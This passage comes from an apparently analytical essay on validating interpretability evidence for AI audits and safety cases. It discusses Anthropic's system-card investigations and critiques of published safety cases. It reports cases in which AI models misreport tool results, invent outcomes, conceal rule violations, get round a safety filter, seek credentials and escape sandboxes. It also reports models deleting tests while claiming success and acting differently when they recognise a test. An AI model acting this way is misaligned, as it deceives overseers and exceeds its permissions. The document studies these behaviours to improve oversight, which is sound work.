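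A higher IIA generally correlated with better predictions, except when the IIA was close to 1. Some states in early layers had a high IIA but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them whether or not it answers correctly. An auditor choosing between two locations with similar IIAs could therefore prefer the one that better predicts behaviour on new inputs.

These results don't settle the question for audits. Huang and colleagues changed parts of the prompt that should not affect the answer, and they needed a known high-level model for each task. They understood the mechanism least for general knowledge, and there the simulation did slightly worse than the model's own confidence on familiar prompts. They also predicted correctness, which for most of their tasks is much easier to label than deception.

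### Flagging inputs outside the validated region

An explanation that covers only some inputs could still be useful if the system can recognise them. Before each decision, a classifier like the one Li and colleagues trained would check whether the input lies inside the validated region. The developer could let the system proceed if it does, and otherwise send the case to a person or restrict what the system may do. With the position-only explanation of Gemma, the classifier would flag about six questions in ten, which is a reason to improve the explanation, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues did, before relying on the flags.

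The classifier can also misclassify inputs, because it learns from those the auditor sampled and must put every new input into one of the groups it knows. It might mistake a prompt containing the supplier's name for an ordinary request and place it inside the region.

Counterfactual simulation could catch some of these cases. Suppose the trigger makes the system deny a tip without changing *K*, its internal record that the tip exists. Copying *K* into a normal run would then produce an admission, and the check would detect the mismatch with the system's real output, a denial. But if the trigger changes *K* itself, copying *K* into the normal run would also produce a denial, and the check would detect no mismatch.

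Variengien and Winsor tried a similar check on prompts that contained a distracting text. They swapped states between each new prompt and one that a person had inspected, and flagged the new prompt if either answer changed. On Pythia-12B, the check caught 94 per cent of prompts containing the text that worked best against that model, and wrongly flagged 5 to 6 per cent of harmless ones. When the distracting text pointed to the right answer, the check caught only 36 per cent and wrongly flagged up to 21 per cent of harmless prompts. An auditor would face the same difficulty with a system that reports honestly only because it has recognised a test.

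False alarms also matter more when the failure is rare. Suppose a check catches 90 per cent of triggered requests and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. If ten in a million requests are triggered, it would catch nine of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms. The developer could run a second automatic test on each flagged request, but a human reviewer would have to read more than 1,000 for every real case.

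## What developers' audits of frontier models do now

Developers already examine the internals of their most capable models before release, but they use quicker, less rigorous methods than interchange interventions. Anthropic describes this work in its system cards, the technical reports it publishes with new models. Its investigators usually start with a transcript in which the model did something odd, rather than with a candidate algorithm, and try several tools to find out why.

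### The tools

Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) and Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describe much the same methods.

Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer of each model, about two thirds of the way through the network, and used its features to see which concepts were active at each word of a transcript. Investigators work out what a feature represents from the texts that activate it most and the words it makes more likely.

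Anthropic's investigators often make a steering vector by recording a model's activations on prompts that involve a concept and on similar prompts that don't, and taking the difference. They add or subtract this vector at every position.

Anthropic's activation oracle is a copy of the model being audited, trained to describe an activation in ordinary language. Given the activation at the end of the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", for example, the oracle described a children's rhyme that would probably continue with a rabbit. The version for Mythos Preview is called an activation verbaliser.

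Attribution graphs cover one output at a time. They trace which features influenced which others in producing that output, so they come closest to describing a mechanism.

Anthropic warns that the verbaliser can invent details, but treats repeated mentions of a concept at several positions as solid evidence that the model represents that concept. Repetition guards against random errors but not systematic ones. For example, a verbaliser that tended to describe any dramatic conversation as a test would do so at every position.

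Anthropic also used features to monitor the training of Mythos Preview. It chose features for concepts such as deception and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), and flagged any transcript on which a feature was more active than on 99 per cent of a reference set. At that threshold, each feature flags about 1 per cent of ordinary transcripts, so 20 independent features would together flag about 18 per cent. Another AI model therefore sorted the flagged transcripts and discarded some, such as those in which the model was only reading about deception. People reviewed the most worrying groups that remained.

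### A false report about a tool

In one test of Opus 4.6, a tool returned 492 as the answer to a maths problem. The right answer was 491, and the model claimed the tool had returned 491. Features related to bugs and deception were active, so Anthropic investigated whether the model meant to deceive.

An attribution graph pointed to a more innocent cause. The model had already worked out an answer while reading the question, before it called the tool. One mechanism used that answer and a competing one used the tool's result, and the first determined the model's final answer.

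The features for deception were active after the model had written 491, and the activation oracle also described the response as deceptive at that point. Anthropic concludes that the wrong report came from the earlier calculation, but that the model then recognised the discrepancy and represented what it had done as misleading, so the features were not simply a false alarm. The timing matters in a causal model of deception, because a representation that forms only after the answer cannot have caused it.

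The graph suggests a small high-level model that an auditor could test. The auditor could run a second prompt whose correct answer is 437 and copy the state that carries the precomputed answer from that run into the original one. If the explanation is right, the AI model should now report 437. If it still reports 491, the auditor has the wrong location. If it reports 492, that would suggest the swap had only damaged the precomputed answer, so the AI model used the tool's result instead. Anthropic reports no test of this kind for the episode.

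Another attribution graph had better support from outside the model. While solving a geometry problem, Opus 4.6 repeatedly calculated the answer as 24 but then wrote 48, with growing signs of distress. The graph traced the 48 to a feature that was already active while the model processed the problem. Anthropic's training records showed that training had wrongly rewarded 48 as the answer to that problem. The records confirm the graph's main implication, that the model had memorised a wrong answer, but they don't prove that every link in the graph is right.

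### Suppressing the model's sense of being tested

The most developed causal experiment in these system cards concerns evaluation awareness. Anthropic investigated whether its models behave well in tests partly because they recognise that they are being tested.

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic built four vectors from contrasting prompts. One pair of prompts contrasted an assistant being tested in a simulated conversation with an assistant talking to a user. As controls, Anthropic built vectors from unrelated contrasts, such as a train arriving at a station versus leaving it.

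Anthropic subtracted each vector at every layer, scaled to a tenth of the average size of the activations in the model's middle layer. This was roughly the strongest subtraction possible before the model's outputs became strange. Anthropic then ran its automated behavioural audit, in which another AI model puts the model through many scenarios and scores its behaviour. It later repeated the experiment on an early version of Mythos Preview with three new vectors.

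| | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview, early version |
|---|---|---|
| Contrasts behind the vectors | Test or ordinary use (two versions); testing or conversation; fiction or reality | Recognising a test or not; monitored or not; behaving differently when observed or not |
| Vectors whose suppression clearly increased misbehaviour | Testing or conversation | All three |
| Largest increases | Cooperating with misuse and with harmful system prompts | Cooperating with misuse |
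| Effect on deceiving users | Small | Small, with no transcript scoring above 4 out of 10 |
| Misbehaviour compared with other models, unsteered | More than Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, less than Sonnet 4.5 | Less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 |

Anthropic describes the overall increases as moderate for both models. The random vectors had much smaller effects on Opus 4.6, so damage from steering does not fully explain the result.

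In scenarios that gave Opus 4.6 a chance to blackmail someone, frame someone for a crime or sabotage research, it misbehaved close to zero per cent of the time, with or without steering. That would be very reassuring if steering had removed the model's awareness of the test. To check whether it had, Anthropic applied the activation oracle to 50 randomly chosen positions in each blackmail transcript. Steering nearly eliminated spoken suspicion, but the oracle still detected unspoken awareness in a fairly high share of transcripts.

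That measurement is hard to interpret because Anthropic counted the model as aware of being tested if any of a transcript's 50 descriptions mentioned a test. If the oracle wrongly mentioned a test at 1 per cent of positions, and its errors were independent, it would flag 39 per cent of transcripts in which the model had no such awareness. Either the steering or the oracle could therefore be at fault.

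For Mythos Preview, Anthropic tried to measure unspoken awareness directly by applying the verbaliser to the punctuation mark that opens each of the model's turns in the behavioural audit. It found no sign of awareness, spoken or unspoken, in 83.0 per cent of turns, ambiguous signs in 9.4 per cent and awareness in 7.6 per cent, most of it unspoken. In real coding sessions inside the company, it found unspoken awareness in seven of about 2,700 turns.

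In one of the audit's scenarios, the model was a shopping assistant for a fictional darknet market, and a user asked it to buy weapons-grade uranium. The model refused. Its written reasoning discussed nuclear proliferation, while the verbaliser described a safety evaluation. The verbaliser's descriptions do not show whether the refusal depended on the model recognising the test.

Anthropic also built a probe for test awareness, but it was noisy and correlated only weakly with the verbaliser's results. An auditor who wanted to swap the variable "this is a test" would need to know which method, if either, had found it.

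### What the steering result supports

The experiment shows that these directions can affect how readily the models cooperate with misuse in Anthropic's scenarios, but not that the models normally use them to recognise a test or that they encode nothing else. A vector that also encoded "this request looks suspicious" would produce the same pattern. The control contrasts about trains cannot rule this out, and a vector for suspicious requests would have been a more demanding control.

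Anthropic gives two interpretations. Opus 4.6 might be more willing to help with misuse in deployment than in tests. Or suspecting a test might be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would be just as suspicious of a real attempt.

A small calculation shows what separates these interpretations. Suppose that the model helps with 2 per cent of harmful requests when it suspects a test and 6 per cent when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in a share *q* of real harmful requests, then the percentage that it helps with is

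$$2q + 6(1-q)$$

The model helps with 2.4 per cent of real harmful requests if *q* is 0.9, and 5.6 per cent if *q* is 0.1. Steering can at best estimate the 2 and 6 per cent rates. It can't estimate *q*, because the experimenter decides when to suppress the variable. The coding sessions don't establish *q* either, because people at the company were using the model for ordinary work. Anthropic notes that awareness might be more common in real situations with higher stakes.

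An interchange intervention on the state for "this is a test" could help here, because the value it copies comes from an actual run. The base would be a harmful request from a test, and the source would be a similar request from real use. If the model represents both requests as tests to the same degree, the swap should change nothing. If it represents only the first as a test, the swap should make it more likely to comply. The auditor would first have to separate this state from the one for "this request is harmful", which Anthropic did not attempt in its experiments.

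### Features for concealment during prohibited actions

The Mythos Preview card also describes a few episodes in which earlier versions of the model broke a rule and then hid the violation. Anthropic's automated monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts from its coding tool, and none involving the final version.

In one episode, the model had instructions not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, it wrote an overly broad search that returned the answer. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, so Anthropic thinks this part was an accident. Once the answer appeared, features for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active. The model submitted the leaked figure but widened its margin of error so that the result would not look suspicious. Features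 for avoiding suspicion and for strategic manipulation were active as it did so.

The features added little in this case, because the model had written out its plan to avoid suspicion. They were more useful in a second episode, where the model needed to edit files it didn't have permission to edit. It found a way to run code with privileges it should not have had, and wrote the code to disable itself afterwards. A comment in the code gave a plausible reason, that this would keep later file comparisons tidy. But features for strategic manipulation and for concealed actions were active, and the verbaliser described a clean-up to avoid detection.

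Anthropic concludes that the model was aware its actions in such episodes were deceptive. The evidence has the same weakness as a probe. Code that removes its own traces looks like concealment whatever the reason for writing it, so the features might represent the kind of code the model was writing rather than the code's purpose.

An auditor could try to separate these explanations by running a second session in which the user asks for the same self-removing code. The auditor would then take the state thought to carry the intention to conceal and replace its value in the original session with its value from the second. This should make the model more likely to tell the user about the workaround if the state carries the intention, but should make no difference if the state represents only the type of code. Anthropic reports no intervention on these features in either cover-up.

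A third episode shows how much an audit's conclusion can depend on the tool. A safety filter stopped the model from writing a dangerous permission setting into a script. The model agreed that the filter was right, then planned to leave a gap where the user could add the setting later. Features for secrecy, evasion and policy violation were active, but the verbaliser's descriptions presented the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the features showed the model was getting around a check, but not that it thought this was wrong. An auditor who had only the features might have reported that the model knowingly violated policy.

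### A feature that works in both directions

In another case, Anthropic did intervene on a feature, and the result is a reason not to infer a feature's role from its name. Mythos Preview was supposed to submit a signed code change but lacked the credentials. It searched the computer for them and eventually tried to extract them from the memory of a running program. A feature for unsafe and risky code was active at several points.

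Strengthening that feature often made the model stop, call the task unsafe and refuse. Weakening it also reduced the search, but the model then pursued the task by ordinary means. If the feature had simply driven the search, strengthening it should have made the model search more. In some other scenarios, moderate strengthening increased the bad behaviour and stronger steering suppressed it.

Anthropic suggests that such features represent both a forbidden action and a sense that it is bad, so that weak activation evokes the idea of the action and strong activation triggers a refusal. If so, a developer who removed the feature because it was active during misbehaviour might also remove what sometimes prevents the misbehaviour.

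A high-level causal model could express this hypothesis with one variable for whether the AI model is considering the action and another for how bad the action seems. The auditor would then try to swap each variable's value while holding the other fixed. Steering a single feature changes both variables, so it cannot test whether they are separate.

Another set of experiments suggests a longer causal chain. Anthropic took real coding sessions in which Mythos Preview had done something destructive, such as deleting files nobody had asked it to delete. Anthropic cut each session off just before that action and let the model continue from that point many times. Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Steering towards frustration, paranoia or perfectionism had the opposite effect.

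Anthropic's explanation is that positive emotion makes the model act at once, while negative emotion makes it stop and think. An auditor could test this by steering the emotion while holding the model's deliberation fixed. If emotion affects destructive actions only through deliberation, their rate should not change. The emotion vectors Anthropic reports came from a large panel of candidates, so the auditor would also need to retest them on fresh sessions.

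Results like these may not hold from one version of a model to the next. Anthropic found that the causal effects of individual features often changed during the later stages of training. Auditors who relied on a feature's effect would therefore have to test it again on the version the developer releases. In some cases, Anthropic had more success explaining an unwanted behaviour by searching the training data for the commands involved.

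### More recent models

Anthropic has continued to use these methods. In June 2026, it reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions for a user, and that interpretability analyses indicated the model was aware these actions were transgressive.

By September, an AI agent was doing much of the auditing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, describes an investigator based on Claude. It read transcripts that behavioural monitoring had flagged and looked for places where the model's internal state differed from what the model had written. Its main tool was a natural language autoencoder, in which a verbaliser describes an activation in words and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards descriptions that make this possible, which encourages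 them to be informative but does not check that every statement in them is true.

The investigator's findings fell into ten patterns, including cases where the model left out a caveat it had treated as important or internally treated a conversation as a test. In one example, the model had rewritten the computer opponent in a browser game and told the user that in its runs the second version won decisively. It had no way to run code in that session, and according to the autoencoder's descriptions, the result was invented.

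Anyone reading the transcript could confirm that the model had run nothing. The internal evidence also suggests that the model represented the claim as false when it made it. That would make the claim a lie rather than a mistake, although it is still difficult to establish what a model believes.

Another pattern is harder to check. In some transcripts, the model reasoned at length about whether to take a harmful action even though the internal descriptions suggested that it had already decided. If the decision is stored before the reasoning starts, replacing it with the opposite decision from another run should change the action even when the written reasoning stays the same. Anthropic reports no interventions in this part of its assessment. It considers the ten patterns consistent with earlier models and not a sign of significant misalignment. Most of the transcripts, and all the activations,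 came from an early snapshot of the model.

The need for causal tests has grown since then. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's results from more than 1,800 scenarios in which the sandbox meant to contain the model was deliberately weakened. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, down from 21 per cent for Mythos 5.1. But Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 also said they suspected they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

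The model may have become more respectful of boundaries, better at recognising tests, or both. Suppressing test awareness in the sandbox scenarios would give a first indication of how much of the improvement depends on that awareness, though the same doubts about what the steering changes would apply.

### Against the causal-abstraction standard

None of Anthropic's cases amounts to a causal-abstraction test, though they fall short in different places.

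| | Suppressing test awareness | Concealment features | The tool's false result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a high-level model? | Only an implied one, in which awareness reduces misbehaviour | No | Informally, two competing sources for the answer |
| Has Anthropic located the variable? | It has directions that separate two kinds of prompt | It has features with plausible names | It has features for each source |
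| Has it intervened on the variable? | Yes, by subtracting a fixed vector | Not in the two cover-ups | Not in the reported analysis |
| Is there a prediction for each output? | No, only for average scores | No | The graph explains 491 after the event |
| What does the evidence cover? | The audit's scenarios and several other tests | Two transcripts from earlier versions | One schematic episode |

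Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) would be hard to calculate for any of them. The steering experiment comes closest, but its outcome is an average score from an AI grader. To calculate IIA, Anthropic would have to state in advance in which scenarios the model should switch from refusing to cooperating when the awareness variable changes, and then count how many times it did.

Outsiders also can do little to fill the gaps, because they lack the weights. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares Anthropic's documentation with system cards from OpenAI and Google and assesses how transparent and verifiable they are. The review did not test the models.

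### Testing the audit on planted flaws

Developers can measure how much an audit misses by running it on a model organism, a model in which they have deliberately planted a flaw. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the September system card, reports that Anthropic trained a version of Opus to reward-hack, and that this model still passed the company's automated alignment assessments and its overall score improved slightly.

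This shows that a model can score well on the behavioural audit and still have a serious flaw, but not whether the white-box tools would have done better. To test this, a developer could give some investigators only the model's outputs and others the internal tools as well, then compare how often each group finds a planted flaw. Some of the models should have no planted flaw, because otherwise an investigator who reported a problem every time would get a perfect score.

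Success in such a trial might not carry over to a flaw that nobody planted. The investigators would know what kind of flaw to look for, and deliberate training on one behaviour may leave an unusually clear trace. The reckless behaviour of Mythos Preview had messier origins. The version from before post-training already showed many of the bad behaviours when Anthropic had it continue the same transcripts. Later training increased cheating and overeagerness but slightly reduced deception and destructive actions.

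Detection can also fail to transfer between artificial cases. The lie detectors that Cooney and colleagues tested did well when a prompt asked the model to lie, but much worse on models trained to lie. Detecting planted flaws is therefore only a minimum test for an auditing tool, and a tool that fails it is probably not ready for an audit.

### Are unverified explanations good enough?

Developers have good practical reasons for using their current methods. These methods work on frontier models, long transcripts and free text, where nobody has yet run a full causal-abstraction test. They don't require a candidate algorithm, so they can reveal problems that nobody thought to look for.

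During the training of Mythos Preview, a feature for guilt helped Anthropic find a bug in a training task. The task required the model to delete some files but gave it no tool for deleting them, so the model emptied them instead. This was a valid solution, but training on it could have taught the model to ignore restrictions that it represented as moral ones. Anthropic could confirm the bug without knowing exactly what the guilt feature does.

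But a plausible explanation can send investigators in the wrong direction or stop them from looking further. The tool's false result at first looked like intentional deception. Investigators could not tell from the name of the unsafe-code feature that strengthening it could make the model refuse. Anthropic discovered both complications only because it went on to trace or change the mechanism.

How much verification an explanation needs depends on how it will be used. A feature that wrongly flags a transcript for review wastes some of the reviewer's time, but if an auditor declares a model honest because a worrying feature is absent, there may be no later check to catch a mistake.

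In one episode from the training of Mythos Preview, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. At about 10 per cent of positions, the verbaliser found signs that the model was thinking about how a grader would judge it. The sparse autoencoder found no feature for awareness of a grader. Anthropic trusted the verbaliser and suspects that the autoencoder was too small to have learned such a feature. The company did not test whether this awareness affected what the model did.

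## Putting a validated explanation into a safety case

An auditor who has validated an explanation still has to show what it means for a decision, such as whether to deploy the system. A safety case does this with claims, arguments and evidence. Reviewers look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. A fidelity score is one piece of evidence, and how well it supports a claim depends mostly on the kind of claim.

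### Four kinds of claim

| Claim | Example from the share-trading system | Support from interchange results |
|---|---|---|
| A mechanism is present | Some internal state carries *R*, whether the manager already knows about the tip | Strong, if the search passes its controls |
| An output depends on a variable | Changing *R* can change the report | Strong, for the inputs tested |
| An explanation is complete for a task | *K*, *R* and *U* account for every report about a trade | Partial, and limited to the inputs and swaps tested |
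| A dangerous mechanism is absent | Nothing in the network leads it to conceal tips | Weak |

Examples are enough to support claims about presence and dependence. If copying *R* from another run repeatedly turns an admission into a denial, some state in the network can affect the report in this way. The auditor still has to consider whether the network normally uses that state, because a swap can work through a pathway that is usually dormant.

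A claim of completeness is more demanding because a single unexplained output counts against it. Yet an explanation can easily meet it without being informative, as the trivial model of the adding network did by predicting every output without describing any steps. Anyone making this claim in a safety case therefore needs to specify which inputs the explanation covers, how many errors they will accept and how much internal detail they are claiming.

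Absence is the hardest claim to show because it covers every possible mechanism, while an auditor can test only those someone has thought of. A search for *R* may fail because the network stores it in a form the search cannot find, or holds several copies, so that changing one has no effect. A network could also deceive people without representing *R* at all.

How much a failed search should reassure anyone depends on how often it would find the mechanism if there were one. Let π be the probability, before the search, that the mechanism exists, and *d* the chance that the search detects it. If the search never raises a false alarm, then

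$$P(\text{mechanism} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{\pi(1-d)}{\pi(1-d) + (1-\pi)}$$

Suppose the probability π that a model contains the mechanism auditors are looking for is 10 per cent, and *d* is the probability that their search would find it if it were there. A search that finds nothing lowers π to 1.1 per cent if *d* is 0.9, but only to 9.1 per cent if *d* is 0.1. Auditors can estimate *d* by planting mechanisms in model organisms, but nobody knows whether the estimate holds for mechanisms that arise by themselves.

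Behavioural tests have the same problem. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, point out that a model which hides a property during testing produces the same test results as a model without it. For such a model *d* is 0, so passing the tests is not evidence that it lacks the property.

### A worked fragment

The claim "reports do not depend on whether the reader already knows" is a manageable absence claim because it names one variable and one output. To support it, the auditor would swap that variable, *R*, and check that the report stays the same.

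That result would mean little on its own, because swapping a state that carries no information would also leave the report unchanged. The auditor therefore needs a positive control, such as asking the system directly whether the manager already knows about the tip. If the chosen state carries *R*, swapping it should change the answer.

All the figures in this fragment are illustrative.

| Part | Content |
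|---|---|
| Claim | Changing whether the manager already knows about a tip switches the report between admission and denial less than 1 per cent of the time |
| Conditions | Version 1.0 of the system, with fixed instructions and tools; single questions about a trade; the system has received a tip, and concealing it would pay |
| Argument | If the manager's knowledge affected the report, changing it in the prompt or in the internal state that carries it should change the report, but neither change does so more than rarely |
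| Evidence 1: prompts | In 1,000 pairs of prompts that differ only in what the manager knows, the report switches in 2 |
| Evidence 2: positive control | Swapping the state thought to carry *R* changes the answer to the direct question, as predicted, in 970 of 1,000 new pairs |
| Evidence 3: internal swap | The same swap switches 4 of 1,000 reports |
| Evidence 4: labels | Two people check 500 labels for *R* and for the report, and confirm 490 |

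With 95 per cent confidence, the true switching rate is below 0.7 per cent for the prompts and below 1 per cent for the internal swaps. Several objections remain open:

- The network may use one copy of *R* to answer direct questions and another to write reports.
- The system may have recognised the tests and reported more honestly than usual.
- The checkers can confirm what a prompt says about the manager, but not that the system believed it.
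- A report can admit the tip and still play it down.
- A rare trigger may be missing from the sample.

The conditions matter because the deceptive rule uses *R* only when there is a tip and there is a benefit to concealing it. If the auditor had drawn situations at random from the eight combinations of *K*, *R* and *U*, three quarters of the tests could not have revealed the dependence. The auditor should also report results separately for each wording of the question. In Shkolnikov's experiments, the effect of the manager's knowledge on Gemma depended heavily on the wording, so this claim would probably have failed for that model.

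Even if the claim is true, the system may not be honest. A system that hides every tip from everyone would pass perfectly, because its reports do not depend on what the manager knows. The safety case therefore needs a second claim, that the system reports the tips it receives.

### From the score to the safety claim

In the fragment, the positive control gives an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 0.97. Several premises separate this score from a conclusion such as "the system will not cause serious losses by misleading managers about tips":

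| Premise | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The score is accurate for the stated inputs and swaps | The auditor stopped testing when the score looked good |
| The state carries *R* | It carries something that usually accompanies *R*, such as whether the scenario seems fictional |
| The report does not use another copy of *R* | A redundant pathway takes over |
| The tests resemble real use | Managers ask follow-up questions that the auditor never tested |
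| The system behaves the same when nobody is testing it | It recognises the tests |
| Admitting the tip is enough to avoid misleading the manager | The report mentions the tip but misrepresents its importance |
| Misleading a manager about a tip is the only relevant route to serious losses | The system can place a ruinous trade without telling anyone |

More trials only help show that the score is accurate. The other premises need different evidence, and the last one is more about the firm's controls than the network.

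Coverage often has the largest effect on the final figure. Suppose that the tested kind of question makes up a share *c* of real use, and that the switching rate there is at most *e*. Without any evidence about the rest, the auditor has to allow for the worst:

$$\text{overall rate} \le c\,e + (1-c)$$

If *c* is 0.85 and *e* is 0.01, the limit is about 16 per cent. Reducing *e* to 0.001 only lowers the limit to about 15 per cent. Raising *c* to 0.99 while keeping *e* at 0.01 lowers it to about 2 per cent. The firm could also send all other kinds of question to a person, so that the safety case no longer relies on the system to answer them.

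### What published safety cases rest on

Published safety cases rest mostly on behavioural tests. In 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a case for using Gemini 2.5 Pro inside the company. It concerns scheming, which here means covertly pursuing aims that the developer did not intend. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, describe its argument, which has two premises:

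$$\text{severe harm} \Rightarrow (\text{stealth} \land \text{awareness}) \qquad\qquad \lnot(\text{stealth} \land \text{awareness})$$

The argument that Gemini cannot cause severe harm by scheming has two premises. The first is that a scheming model would need both the stealth of the most capable humans and at least a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm. The second is that Gemini lacks at least one of these. The evidence for the second premise comes from tasks designed to measure stealth and situational awareness.

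Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months. They praised its clear structure and DeepMind's decision to publish the evaluations, but they found problems with both premises.

They answered the first with examples of severe harm that required no stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital cost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. These accidents show that ordinary oversight can miss a single disastrous change, but not how easily a scheming model could get past human checks.

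For the second premise, the reviewers asked whether the test results would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. They judged that the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini does poorly on those particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacks the abilities in real use. The case also didn't rule out sandbagging (deliberately underperforming in a test).

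The reviewers applied the standards for a real deployment decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case for one or published it only as research. The case did not define severe harm, so the reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

Internal evidence could help with only some of these problems. An auditor investigating sandbagging might look for an internal state that causes the model to underperform. But if severe harm is possible without stealth, the first premise fails regardless of what an auditor finds in Gemini's activations.

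Mechanistic evidence is rare in safety cases. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies collected up to August 2025. It lists six that explicitly use mechanistic evidence and four more that contain something equivalent, compared with 42 that explicitly use behavioural evidence. The mechanistic category also includes attribution and checks of subsystems, so even fewer studies may involve interventions on a network.

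Lee and colleagues also found that many safety cases don't state how independent, recent or reproducible their evidence is, or what it covers. At most 10 per cent of the studies connect their claims to monitoring after deployment. Adding a new kind of evidence would not fix these omissions, and reporting an IIA without stating the input distribution would be a further omission.

### When a simplification is true enough

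Every high-level model is false in some respects. The four-variable model treats *R* as yes or no, although a manager may have heard only a rumour. Anyone writing a safety case has to decide when such a simplification is acceptable.

In a second paper from 2026, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues use the philosopher Catherine Elgin's idea of a "felicitous falsehood". This is a deliberately inaccurate description that helps people understand something by making its important structure easier to see. A safety case can use one if it is "true enough" for the decision.

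A felicitous falsehood differs from an assumption, which people accept for the sake of argument and which may turn out to be true. The people writing a safety case already know that a felicitous falsehood is inaccurate, so they have to show that the inaccuracy doesn't matter for the decision. If they can't, reviewers should treat the inaccuracy as a defeater.

Barrett and colleagues tried this on a fictional robotics company that wants to use a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5. They examined four simplifications inherited from DeepMind's case, including using human stealth in place of AI stealth. None qualified, because three lacked evidence and became defeaters, and changes to the company's safety case had made the fourth irrelevant.

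Suppose the four-variable model predicts 97 per cent of the share-trading system's reports. If the firm uses the model to choose which reports a person should read first, the errors mostly waste reading time, and the model is probably true enough. If the firm wants to stop having people read the reports, the same score may not be enough, because the firm also needs to know whether the other 3 per cent are harmless or are concentrated where the system hides tips.

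The decision under consideration can therefore change to fit the evidence. In the robotics example, the team could not justify deploying the agent, so it instead asked whether to invest in better controls and gather more evidence.

The decision-maker does not have to understand everything in the safety case. Barrett and colleagues suggest asking, for each part, whether the decision-maker understands it and whether the decision depends on that understanding. A manager could reasonably rely on an expert's check of how distributed alignment search works. But a manager who does not realise that the tests left out 15 per cent of real questions lacks information that could change the decision.

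### Proposed standards for mechanistic evidence

Researchers have proposed several standards for deciding when to trust an explanation of a network. These standards focus on different parts of the process from experiment to decision.

*What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, sets out eight requirements for a whole audit. Under these requirements, domain experts, such as doctors or lawyers, define the safety properties, and technical auditors find and validate the relevant circuits. Someone then has to translate the explanation into the experts' concepts and estimate its coverage. If the developer corrects a fault, the auditor checks that the correction lasts and has no harmful side effects.

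The paper concludes that current methods fail two of the eight requirements. They cannot automatically locate circuits at scale or faithfully translate explanations into domain concepts with measured coverage. In the worked fragment, these gaps affect the search for *R* and the step from "this direction changes the answer" to "the system knows that its manager knows".

*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) proposes a disclosure standard for individual papers. An identification assumption is a condition that must hold for a result to establish a causal claim. For example, a high IIA supports a claim about a network's mechanism only if the search found a real correspondence rather than an artefact of its own optimisation.

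They want researchers to:

1. State in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim.
2. Name the strategy that is supposed to establish it.
3. List the assumptions, with reasons and evidence for each.
4. Test each core assumption, show how the conclusions would change if it were wrong, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Discuss what follows if the key assumptions fail.

Two people coded a sample of 30 papers and found none with a dedicated section on these assumptions, but they worked only from titles, abstracts and publication details, which would rarely show whether such a section exists. A separate check searched the main texts of ten papers and also found no dedicated section, though six papers discussed the assumptions in part. Neither sample was random, so the results don't show how common the problem is across the field. Disclosure matters however common the problem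 is, because a reader cannot assess a causal conclusion without knowing what it assumes.

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) calls for reviewing to continue after publication. Its example is two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of how networks learn a type of mathematical operation. A third paper later found that both were partly right, but that their different methods had made the results impossible to compare.

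Their proposal, published at the computational linguistics conference ACL, is a shared platform where researchers would post replications, failed experiments and criticisms that don't warrant their own paper. The community would turn recurring lessons into guidelines and revise them as methods improve. Software would also record which assumptions and experiments each claim depends on. If later work showed that the labels for *R* were wrong, for instance, everyone relying on the fragment would get a warning.

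This could help auditors, who need to know about failed attempts as well as successes. But the platform would depend on researchers volunteering their time, and Lan and colleagues have not yet tested whether they would. An auditor working with a closed model might also be unable to publish the results that others need to check.

### Should safety cases require internal evidence?

Seth and Sankarapu give the most direct argument for using internal evidence. They accept that behavioural tests are often enough to show that a capability is present or to measure bias. But they object to relying on these tests for claims that a model has no hidden objectives or does not deceive, because its good behaviour might be part of the deception. They cite an experiment in which teams with interpretability tools were much better at uncovering a model's hidden objective than a team denied access to the data.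 Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) had made a related case in *Interpretability as Alignment* for verifiable causal evidence in audits, certification and insurance.

One objection is that other industries manage serious risks with tests and well-constructed safety cases. Seth and Sankarapu reply that engineers understand how aircraft and medical devices fail much better than anyone understands how frontier AI fails. Another objection is that developers could assume the model is misaligned and build controls that limit the damage. They would then have to show that the controls work, instead of proving that a dangerous mechanism is absent.

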